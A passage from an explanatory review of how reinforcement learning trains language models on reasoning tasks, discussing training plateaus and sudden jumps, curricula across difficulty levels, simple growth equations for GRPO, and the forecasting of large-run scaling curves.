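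The paper also describes the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. Two sample responses, both to a problem asking for the sequence blue, red, red, red, make this less clear. Before training, the model already proposed the right strategy, a finite-state machine, which is a program that keeps track of how much of the pattern it has matched so far. But its program rejected any tape that started with red, so it checked whether the tape began with the pattern instead of whether it contained it. It also left out the node types that the new syntax requires. After training, the model proposed the same kind of machine and got the transitions right. This is only one pair of responses, but it suggests that the model may have learned to carry out a familiar idea in an unfamiliar language. That is still a large practical change for a model that had failed every time.

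### Repeats, and a plateau that did not end

The pattern recurred when Sun and colleagues trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on HAS. It also appeared when they trained the original Qwen model on REGEX, a task family in which the tape must match a pattern with repeated parts. In the REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the task, so a test at the end would not have detected the ability.

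A fourth run had no warm-up, which makes it the most useful for judging how much the warm-up matters. It used BouncingSim, a set of tasks in which the model writes a program to predict where polygon-shaped balls will be after bouncing around inside moving or rotating containers. The training set had 6,000 problems from six families, all at the lowest of five difficulty levels. The starting model occasionally solved some of them, so Sun and colleagues used the binary reward from the first step. After a long stretch near zero, the share of full passes jumped to about 70% around step 200. The run lasted 300 steps, so if the score reached 10% of its total rise only at about step 200, the ratio of climb to wait is at most 0.5.

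A plateau can continue without a jump, as it did on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family. The program has to put a sequence at the front of the tape, but painters can add colours only at the end. Partial credit rose modestly and then levelled off, while the share of full passes stayed at zero. On HAS, a few programs were already passing every test by the time training switched to the binary reward. Full passes during the warm-up may therefore be a better sign of whether a jump will follow than the partial-credit score, though two families are too few to establish this.

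Sun and colleagues found that practice on related families could also replace the warm-up. They first trained the model on three basic Manufactoria families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. COMPR is about as difficult as REGEX, but it requires the model to read the colours as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. The model that had practised on REGEX then mastered HAS almost completely, while the one that had practised on COMPR stayed at a low pass rate. REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, so the benefit seems to depend on whether the practice teaches part of the target skill.

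Adding up to three earlier successful solutions to the attempts on a problem made the jump happen sooner, but performance then climbed more slowly than with ordinary GRPO. Showing the model the test cases it had failed and letting it continue also made the jump happen sooner, but made training less stable. The timing of a jump therefore depends on the whole training recipe as well as the model and task.

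### How far the new skill carried over

The 100 HAS test problems differ from the training problems only in the sequence to be found. BouncingSim allowed a harder test, in which the trained model solved 70% to 85% of new problems at its training difficulty, 50% to 75% one level up, 15% to 50% two levels up and under 10% three levels up.

The trained model did better when a problem combined features it had met separately, such as a container that both rotates and moves. On several such combinations, its score rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is easier in programming than in mathematics because a program can merge two pieces of simulation code without a new idea. The model stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution, such as those where the starting conditions make the ball repeat a perfectly regular path.

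These results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the jump. They also show that a model may suddenly master one difficulty level yet still fail almost completely three levels higher.

### Two meanings of "grokking"

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but that term originally meant a late rise in a network's test score after it had already fitted its training data. On HAS, the training score itself stayed near zero and then jumped. During the plateau, the only correct solutions the model could have memorised were the rare ones it produced.

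*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a model trained on a single problem kept improving on other problems after its training accuracy had levelled off. This is closer to the original sense of grokking, but the paper distinguishes the two because grokking depends heavily on weight decay, a training term that pulls weights towards zero, whereas the one-example gains came mainly from the reinforcement-learning objective.

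Original grokking would not show up in the training reward, so anyone monitoring a run would have to test the model on new problems to detect it. The DELTA kind shows up in the training reward as it happens, provided that the reward on the hard tasks is plotted separately.

### Getting away from zero reward

Partial credit worked on HAS because a program that was wrong overall could still pass some test cases. Other ways of making the reward more informative can fail. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a simple search task. Each graph had a centre with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and the model had to find the path from the centre to a named endpoint. Before reinforcement learning, the model never succeeded.

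Prakash and Buvanesh tried Dr. GRPO and three methods designed for sparse rewards, and none produced a single success. One of these methods, VinePPO, scores a reasoning step by continuing from it several times and counting how often the continuations succeed. If every continuation fails, every step scores zero, so scoring steps individually doesn't help. A second method could use a stronger helper model to score the steps. With helpers that solved about 65% or 85% of the graphs, it gave a usable signal for half or more of the steps, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of these methods themselves because no official code existed, so their implementations may explain part of the failure. All four methods worked on a much smaller graph that the model could solve about 20% of the time at the start.

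The model learned the large-graph task with an ordinary binary reward when the training data included an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes each. Two other easy mixtures failed. With two-branch graphs, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With branches two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases, the training reward settled near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the data. As with REGEX and COMPR, easier examples helped only if they taught something the hard task needed.

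### Learning to combine known skills

DELTA shows a jump on a task built from unfamiliar parts. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a model that knew every part and had to learn to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. The model wrote worked answers while it could see the definitions, and they then fine-tuned it on the correct answers with the definitions removed.

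In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names and had to predict the output of either a single function or one function applied to the result of another. Yuan and colleagues trained on combinations from one group of functions and tested on combinations from another. They compared reinforcement learning with repeated fine-tuning on correct answers.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
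|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on correct two-function answers | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Only reinforcement learning on combinations taught the model to combine functions in general. Although it had never trained on three functions in a row, its accuracy on such problems rose from about 5% to nearly 30%, and its accuracy on four functions rose from 1% to 15%. Before this training, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination. Afterwards, those errors disappeared, and most failures came from getting a single function wrong.

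The skill of combining string functions also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of three-number problems. After reinforcement learning on string combinations alone, it solved 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

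These experiments are also relevant to the pass@k dispute. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts, the opposite of the pattern in which extra attempts let the base model catch up.

Yuan and colleagues do not claim a plateau, and their set-up gives little reason to expect a long one. Their model already solved about 5% of three-function problems, so it would have found correct answers to two-function problems from the first steps of training. A model can therefore learn to solve problems it nearly always failed before without first going through hundreds of steps with a success rate near zero and then improving suddenly.

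### The edge of what a model can do

Whether reinforcement learning can teach a task at all should then depend on how far the task lies beyond the starting model's abilities. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, could set this distance exactly because they trained their own models from scratch. These were tiny models, with 100 million weights, trained only on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations, and reinforcement learning then used problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the result were right.

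On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. When the training problems were too far beyond pretraining, the gains disappeared. Zhang and colleagues call the range that produces these gains the model's "edge of competence". They argue that the two sides of the pass@k dispute got different results because they tested models at different distances from that edge.

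HAS is consistent with this, even though the starting model failed it at pass@128 and later mastered it. Training on HAS with the binary reward alone failed. After the warm-up, the model achieved rare full passes, so the task was already at the edge of the model's ability when training switched to the binary reward.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues found a threshold in the pretraining data. For one story setting, they included only the simplest problems, those with two operations, in pretraining. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The threshold separates models with different pretraining, so it doesn't show a jump within one run. But it means two models with almost the same pretraining data could respond very differently to the same reinforcement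 learning.

Mid-training can supply the missing experience. Zhang and colleagues split a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, and the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the budget on reinforcement learning worked best for those problems, but spending a small share on it was enough to get the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

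### From synthetic tasks to ordinary runs

A plateau like the one on HAS, which started from no successes and ended only because of a two-stage reward, is probably unusual in an ordinary run. Zhang and colleagues advise choosing tasks that the model fails on a single attempt but can solve given many, a rule that would have excluded HAS at the start. Mid-training on worked reasoning also makes complete failure less common. The BouncingSim result is more relevant to ordinary runs, because it needed only a binary reward and tasks that the model could seldom solve. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives similar plateaus mathematically for training data with large gaps in difficulty.

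The uniformity of the tasks is a larger obstacle. A working method for HAS solves every problem in the family, so the whole curve can rise at once. In a mixed training set, averaging could hide jumps on single skills, as it could in R1-Zero's MATH scores. Sun and colleagues make this point and recommend tracking the hardest problems separately. The DELTA jumps are also measured in full passes, which require a program to pass every test case. Rescoring the same programs by the share of test cases passed might show a steadier rise. The published settings list a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the timing of the jump would vary between otherwise identical runs.

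Evidence from ordinary mathematics problems is more limited. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on the same 1,024 problems and recorded when a problem went from no correct answers to at least one, which they call a "zero-to-one" jump. Wrong attempts at problems that the model soon solved showed more uncertainty in their opening tokens than wrong attempts at problems that stayed unsolved, which suggests that some failures are closer to success than others.

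But these jumps went in both directions. In one set of runs, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. Chance alone can produce many such changes. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. A problem with a constant success rate of 1 in 64 has a 63% chance of passing that test each time, so even without any learning it would go from unsolved to solved between two given tests 23% of the time. On Math-Beyond, a separate set of hard problems, 12 of 134 unsolved problems became solved and about five went the other way. That suggests some real progress, but a first correct answer is a much smaller gain than the near-total mastery that followed the plateau on HAS.

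## Why can steady updates produce a sudden rise?

Performance in the BouncingSim run jumped even though the reward and update rule stayed the same, so a sudden rise doesn't need a sudden change in the training procedure. A model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from, and it learns faster once it succeeds more often. How long performance stays low before the rise also depends on chance and on the other tasks in the training set.

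### One task and one adjustable number

The simplest case is an illustration, far removed from any real language model. Suppose a model either solves a task, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0. A single adjustable number z, the logit, sets its success probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a logit of −6.9 gives p = 0.001. The average reward equals p, so training raises z at a speed set by how steeply p rises with z. That slope is p(1 − p). The same slope also converts movement in z into movement in p, so it enters twice:

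dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

While the success probability p is small, its growth rate is roughly proportional to p². One factor of p arises because the model rarely succeeds, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. The other arises because a given change in z changes p less when p is small. Raising z by 0.1 takes p from 0.500 to 0.525, but only from 0.010 to 0.011. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same squared factor for GRPO by sorting a model's answers to one prompt into good and bad ones.

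The equation has an exact solution. The time needed to go from p₀ to p₁ is F(p₁) − F(p₀), where

F(p) = 2 ln(p / (1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p

For a model that starts at p = 0.001, this gives the following times, in units that depend on the learning rate.

| Success probability | Time since the start |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 501 |
| 0.01 | 905 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,013 |
| 0.9 | 1,026 |
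| 0.99 | 1,121 |

The model takes about 1,000 time units to reach a 10% success rate. Halfway through that period, its success rate has only doubled, from 0.1% to 0.2%. After reaching 10%, it rises sharply to 90% in about 27 time units, roughly 3% of the time it took to reach 10%.

Almost all of that sharpness comes from the low starting point. The ratio is 0.27 for a model that starts at p = 0.01 and 3.4 for one that starts at p = 0.1. The same rule can therefore produce a jump on one task and an unremarkable curve on another.

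The logit rises slowly and then quickly, unlike per-step accuracy in the earlier ten-step example. It takes 1,000 time units to rise by 4.7, from −6.9 to −2.2, and then only 27 to rise by another 4.4. Plotting the logit instead of the success rate would therefore not remove the jump.

The long wait does not depend on this particular formula either. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) analyses a learner that adjusts one number towards a target and earns reward only when it lands close by. The chance of reward follows a bell curve centred on the target, so the pull towards the target is proportional to x·e^(−x²/2), where x is the distance from the target in standard deviations of the curve. At five standard deviations, the pull is about 1,800 times weaker than at three. If the reward instead gives graded feedback at any distance, the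 time to reach the target grows only with the logarithm of the distance.

### What GRPO changes

GRPO magnifies rare successes, which shortens the wait. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate its average update for the one-number case exactly. If k of G attempts succeed, the push on z is

√(k(G − k)) / G

When the success probability p is small, a group of G attempts nearly always contains either no successes or one. A group with one success occurs with probability about G·p and gives a push of √(G − 1)/G. The average push is therefore about √(G − 1)·p, compared with p in the simple equation. For groups of 16, learning is 3.87 times as fast.

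Starting at p = 0.001, the wait for a 10% success rate then falls from about 1,000 time units to about 260. The climb from 10% to 90% also shortens, to about 12 units, so the ratio of climb to wait is still only 0.04. The wait still scales with 1/p₀, so a task that starts with one tenth the success rate takes about ten times as long to reach 10%.

Only very large groups change that scaling. As Rad and colleagues show, when every group is large enough to contain many successes, the growth equation becomes

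dp/dt = p^1.5 (1 − p)^1.5

The wait then scales with 1/√p₀. From p = 0.001, it would last about 58 units, and the climb would take about 11 more. But Bay and Yearick's rule for choosing a group size implies that a task with a success rate of 0.001 would need at least 1,250 attempts per step to get 90% of the large-group update, far more than the eight or sixteen in some runs. They note that the rule understates the requirement when successes are this rare.

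Small groups waste many attempts because a group gives no signal when all its attempts succeed or all fail. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ᴳ + pᴳ. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. They also simulated training on 6,000 independent one-number tasks. GRPO improved on the hardest tasks, while Dr. GRPO, which does not magnify rare successes, stalled on them.

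Checker errors can also lengthen the plateau. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, those answers also earn a positive advantage, and a rare correct answer stands out less. In Rad and colleagues' equation for large groups, a checker that accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones lengthens the wait from 58 units to about 240. They find that such noise slows learning without changing where it ends, as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. When it accepts wrong answers more often, training makes the model worse. They saw the same reversal when they trained a model with 3 billion weights to write Python and deliberately corrupted its rewards.

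These time units don't translate directly into training steps. Many runs use Adam, an optimizer that rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so a weak signal doesn't necessarily produce an equally small update. A real model also trains on many prompts at once, and what it learns from one can change its success rate on another.

### How much of the plateau is luck

The growth equation describes average updates, but the updates in a real run depend on the successes the model happens to sample. Sun and colleagues' HAS runs used 768 rollouts per step. If every prompt had the same success probability p, 54% of steps would contain at least one success at p = 0.001, compared with about one step in 130 at p = 0.00001.

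In the second case, one run in ten would have its first success within 14 steps, and another one in ten would still have had none after 300, even if the runs differed only in their random seed.

This luck affects the timing of the jump more when the model learns more from each success. To go from p = 0.001 to p = 0.1, the logit has to rise by 4.7. If each success raises it by 0.01, the model needs about 470 successes, and most of the luck averages out. The wait then has a standard deviation across runs of about 7% of its mean. If each success raises the logit by 1, the model needs only about five, and the standard deviation is nearly 70% of the mean.

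*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on a single hard mathematics problem. The model often received no reward until one attempt succeeded by chance, after which it quickly learned to repeat the success. An observer can learn little from such a plateau about how close the jump is, because the model barely changes before the lucky attempt.

### Why gaps in difficulty matter

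In the one-number case, a task that starts with a success probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot reliably take a model beyond what it can already sometimes do. But that conclusion depends on treating each prompt in isolation. Prakash and Buvanesh's model started at zero on the large graphs and learned them with the help of easier ones.

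Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, work out mathematically when easier tasks can help in this way. Each task gives the model a starting state and a list of L moves to apply in order, and longer lists make the task harder. For example, the states could be arrangements of a few cards and the moves could be shuffles. The model writes down the state after each move but is rewarded only if the final state is correct.

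The model in the proof is a one-layer transformer with two parts. One part can already apply a single move almost perfectly, and Huang and colleagues keep it frozen. Reinforcement learning trains the other part, the attention layer, which has to find the right move in the list at each step. At the start, this layer spreads its attention evenly over the whole list.

What matters is the margin Δ, the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. Apart from lucky guesses, the model solves a task of length L with a probability of about Δᴸ. The learning signal from that task is proportional to

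Δᴸ(1 − Δ)

The factor Δᴸ keeps the signal tiny while the model makes too many errors to finish a long task, and the factor 1 − Δ makes it tiny again once the model has almost nothing left to learn. The table below shows this for three lengths. It does not account for longer lists also spreading attention more thinly, which lowers the margin.

| Margin Δ | Signal, 5 moves | Signal, 10 moves | Signal, 100 moves |
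|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0156 | 0.0005 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.80 | 0.0655 | 0.0215 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 0.0387 | 0.0299 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 | 0.0037 |

A model trained only on 100-move tasks would make almost no progress, because these tasks give practically no signal when the margin is low. Huang and colleagues prove that early in training, the signal shrinks exponentially as tasks get longer, while the success rate stays at chance. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it corrects every intermediate state instead of scoring only the last.

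Adding five-move tasks gives the model a way to improve its margin. If the set also contains ten-move tasks, the model starts to learn from them while it is still learning a lot from the five-move tasks. At a margin of 0.80, the ten-move signal is already a third as large as the five-move signal. Progress on one length therefore overlaps with progress on the next, which Huang and colleagues compare to a relay.

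If the next tasks have 100 moves, the model has to get much closer to perfect on the short tasks before the long ones provide a useful signal. By then, the short tasks also provide little signal, so the margin grows slowly. During this period, rewards are near their maximum on the short tasks and at chance on the long ones, so they don't show that the attention layer is still improving. Once the model begins to succeed on the long tasks, those successes provide a signal and it masters the tasks quickly.

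In the proof, a length is visible when the model solves 1% of tasks of that length and mastered when it solves 99%. If the ratio between neighbouring lengths is very large, the plateau between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next grows in proportion to dᶜ⁻¹, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of possible states and C is a constant that reflects how decisively the frozen part picks the next state. The climb from visible to mastered grows at most in proportion to the length of the list, which is far smaller than dᶜ⁻¹.

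For a moderate ratio R, the exponent falls from C − 1 to at most C − 1 − C²/(C + R). If C were 10 and tasks doubled in length from one level to the next (R = 2), the exponent would fall from 9 to at most about 0.7. The climb is no faster than before, but the wait before it is much shorter, which makes the curve smoother.

These results apply to a very restricted setting. They assume a number of states that grows without limit, a small learning rate, and exact average updates, which remove the luck described above. Tasks differ in difficulty only through their length, and all require the same skill, which the model already has. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in practice may require rarer skills, or planning and search, which their theory doesn't cover. HAS, with its unfamiliar syntax, may be such a case.

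### Tests of the theory

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network that resembled the one in the proof, using 96 states. When they trained it on a single length, it learned lists of five moves but made almost no progress on lists of 15 or 45. When they mixed lengths of 5, 15 and 45, each three times the one before, it made progress on the shorter lists first and then on the longer ones. With lengths of 5 and 35, a ratio of seven, reward on the longer lists stayed near zero for the whole run.

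They then trained two Qwen language models to multiply whole numbers with the same number of digits, rewarding only exactly correct answers. Training ran for 1,000 steps using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. Every 25 steps, they tested each model on 200 new problems of each digit length.

| Model | Trained on one digit length | Closely spaced mixture | Widely spaced mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
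| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Learned 3 and 4, stayed at zero on 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Learned 4, 5 and 6 | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

The smaller model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained on three or four digits alone, but it solved no five-digit test problems in 1,000 steps. Training the larger model on a single length also improved its accuracy on neighbouring lengths, from three digits up to nine.

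With the closely spaced mixtures, the models learned the digit lengths in order, each starting to improve soon after the one before it had made substantial progress. Performance on even the hardest length eventually rose well above zero. With the widely spaced mixtures, performance on the next length stayed on a long plateau, and performance on the hardest stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps.

These results support the plateau better than the jump, although Huang and colleagues say the results validate both halves of their theory. A curve that never leaves zero is equally consistent with a jump at step 1,500 and with a task the model would never have learned.

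The comparison is cleaner for the smaller model, because nine digits was the hardest length in both of its mixtures. Nine-digit problems made up a third of the training prompts in the widely spaced mixture and a seventh in the other, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain the failure. For the larger model, the hardest length was 18 digits in one mixture and 10 in the other, so it may have failed on the 18-digit problems because they were too hard. Ten-digit problems are a better comparison for that model, since they made up a third of both mixtures.

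The experiments also don't establish how large a gap has to be to cause a plateau. The step from six digits to ten, a ratio of 1.67, counted as small for the larger model, while the step from six to nine, a ratio of 1.5, was part of the widely spaced mixture for the smaller one. The number of digits isn't a direct measure of the work involved either. Long multiplication of two N-digit numbers takes N² single-digit products, so going from three digits to six quadruples that part of the calculation. Whether a gap is large seems to depend on the model and the task, so it would have to be measured for each.

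### What a wider range of tasks should do to a run

If the theory holds more generally, a training set that covers a broad range of difficulty without gaps should produce gradual progress, and removing the middle of the range should produce longer plateaus and sharper jumps. Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiments give some support. They trained a model on an equal mix of four kinds of graph: the large ones, the medium-sized ones, and the two very easy kinds that had failed separately. The model learned all four. A developer may therefore not need to know in advance which easier tasks will help, as long as the mixture includes the useful ones.

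Qu and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 256 hard problems, each of which it had failed 128 times in a row, and added 256 easier ones that it solved about 30% of the time. The number of hard problems the model could solve in 32 attempts rose faster at first than when it trained on the hard problems alone, but levelled off at a lower number. Adding problems it already solved about 60% of the time made the result even worse.

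They attribute this to ray interference, an effect that *Ray Interference* (2019) described in reinforcement learning before the method was applied to language models. Tasks that share weights can pull those weights in different directions. Since a model learns only from its own attempts, the tasks at which it already succeeds dominate the updates, and progress on the others can stall. In an experiment with two problems, Qu and colleagues found that adding an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on a hard one. They report the effect of a closely related easy problem inconsistently. According to the main text, it slightly sped up learning, but according to a figure caption, the hard problem took many more steps than it did alone.

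This limits the theory without quite contradicting it. A set that jumps from problems solved 30% of the time to problems never solved in 128 attempts has a large gap in difficulty, and widening that gap made things worse, as the theory would predict. But the theory doesn't account for easy tasks that do harm, because all its tasks use the same skill. A broad range of difficulty should help most when the easier tasks teach part of what the harder ones need.

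Qu and colleagues' remedy fits that interpretation. They gave the model the opening of a human-written solution to a hard problem and had it finish the solution, while also training it on the same problem without help. This creates an easier task that is certain to be relevant. After this training, the model could solve about 13% more of the hard problems within eight attempts than it could after training on any of the mixtures with easy problems.

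Testing the prediction takes care, because a broad range of difficulty can smooth the average reward even if no task helps another. Suppose many independent tasks each follow the simple growth equation, with starting success rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.1. For each of the hardest tasks, the climb lasts about 0.03 times as long as the wait. But the tasks climb at different times, so for the average over all of them, the climb lasts about 30 times as long as the wait.

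A fair test would therefore plot each level of difficulty separately. It would train the same model on the same hard tasks, with the same number of attempts at each, and vary only whether the training set included related tasks of intermediate difficulty. It would need several random seeds to separate the effect of the difficulty gap from luck, and runs long enough for the plateaus to end. If the model took just as long to start improving on the hard tasks when the intermediate ones were included, the relay explanation would be wrong for that model, however smooth its average reward looked.

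## Do large training runs improve smoothly or in jumps?

The clearest plateaus appear on sets of closely related tasks, such as HAS or long multiplication. A large run mixes thousands of different problems, and its developers mostly track an average score. In the best-documented runs, that average rises smoothly enough for researchers to predict later scores from a curve fitted to earlier ones. The average could rise smoothly even if the model learned each skill in a jump.

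### A forecast for a 100,000 GPU-hour run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement-learning runs, mostly in mathematics. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion weights for 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero's run but on newer hardware. Every 100 steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems and recorded the average pass rate. They then fitted this curve:

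R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later scores followed it closely. The estimated ceiling was 64.5% based on the first half of the run and 65.5% based on the whole run. In three repeats of a smaller run, the ceilings varied by up to 1.5 percentage points either way, so they use a margin of error of two points. The one-point difference between the two estimates is well within that margin.

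The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, put the ceiling at 100% when fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered it to 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% for both ranges. Khatri and colleagues normally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate climbs fastest, but including them in the fit for this run did not change the forecast.

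The fitted curve also gives a value for the ratio of climb to wait. With C_mid at about 10,900 GPU-hours and B at 1.70, the model covers 10% of its total gain by about 3,000 GPU-hours and 90% by about 39,700. The ratio is therefore about 12, between the 8 of a straight line and the 20 or so of an exponential approach to a ceiling. For this formula, the ratio depends only on B:

ratio = 81^(1/B) − 1

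A ratio below 1 would need a B above 6.3. Khatri and colleagues list B values for their large runs from 1.09, for programming problems, to 2.44, which correspond to ratios from about 55 down to about 5. Their charts can make the improvement look more sudden because they show the curve on a logarithmic compute scale, where it starts slowly and is steep in the middle.

### How much was left to predict

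The forecast was easier than the size of the run suggests. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Even if the starting pass rate had been zero, the second half of the run would have added only about three percentage points.

The other forecasts have the same weakness. For the standard 8-billion-weight recipe, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 8,000, during which the curve rises from 90% of the total gain to 97%. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000, during which the curve rises from 90% to 98%. These results are good evidence that a stable run levels off predictably, but much weaker evidence that anyone could predict a rise before it began.

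Khatri and colleagues also wanted training recipes that scale reliably, and they dropped or modified those that became unstable. The best forecasts therefore come from runs selected partly for their stability.

Smooth improvement on one set of problems may not carry over to another. In one set of runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out training problems kept rising. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared fitted curves with later training results and found that the curves' reliability varied with the training data and the subject tested. They also trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

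Cheng and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified model of training, that a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute can each approximate progress over a limited range. A good fit to part of a run is therefore not enough to determine the shape of the rest.

### One direction of change in the weights

Another group looked for regularity in the weights themselves. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took each weight matrix after training and subtracted its starting value. They then applied singular value decomposition, which splits the resulting matrix of changes ΔW into a sum of simple patterns, largest first:

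ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one direction in the matrix's input (v) and pushes the output in one direction (u), with strength σ. A ΔW with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a single pattern needs only 8,193.

Cai and colleagues kept only the first pattern in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the starting weights. The resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' performance. This did not work for supervised fine-tuning. On MATH-500, a fine-tuned model rebuilt this way had 2.5% of the original's accuracy.

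The 99% figure is a ratio of accuracies, although the paper also describes it as a share of the gain. If training raised a model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, a rebuilt model with 99% of the final accuracy would score 79.2%, which is 92% of the gain. Recovering that much from such a small part of the change would still be remarkable. The number of cases is unclear because the abstract lists 8 models and 7 algorithms, while the introduction lists 13 and 10. The ten methods in the appendix include supervised fine-tuning and two forms of distillation.

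The second claim is that this pattern moves linearly during training. For each matrix, Cai and colleagues collected the direction u₁ at successive checkpoints and used partial least squares to find the combination of its entries that best tracked the model's accuracy. They then fitted a straight line between that combination and accuracy. The average R² was 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. The fit relates the weights to accuracy, not to the step number, so it could be just as good if both jumped at the same step. It also uses thousands of entries to match relatively few checkpoints. With 200 checkpoints and 4,096 independent random numbers at each, the same method would give an R² of about 0.95 on the checkpoints used for the fit, even though the numbers would have no relation to accuracy. Predictions beyond those checkpoints are a better test.

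### What the early checkpoints predicted

Cai and colleagues made such predictions with a method they call AlphaRL. They take the first pattern at each early checkpoint, this time including its size, and fit a line relating it to the checkpoint's relative accuracy on MATH-500. They then extend the line to a relative accuracy of 1, calculate the corresponding weights and test a model with them.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base using the first 40% of training. DAPO and RLOO are reinforcement-learning methods related to GRPO. Scores are averages over six benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because a few published averages are slightly off.

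| Method | At 40% of training | Predicted weights | Fully trained | Share of remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.2 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 59% |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 44% |

Cai and colleagues report that the GRPO and RLOO models retain about 96% of final performance, which is roughly right. But a model stopped at 40% of training already had about 90%, so the last column better shows how much the prediction added.

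The method predicts a set of weights for a target accuracy that someone has to supply. The paper defines relative accuracy using the fully trained model's score, which a team in the middle of a run wouldn't know. The team therefore couldn't use the method to predict that an ability will appear at, say, step 600.

It also did worst when most of the gain was still to come. Cai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights to play Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, against itself. They measured its win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

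| Share of training completed | Win rate | Win rate with predicted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 12% |
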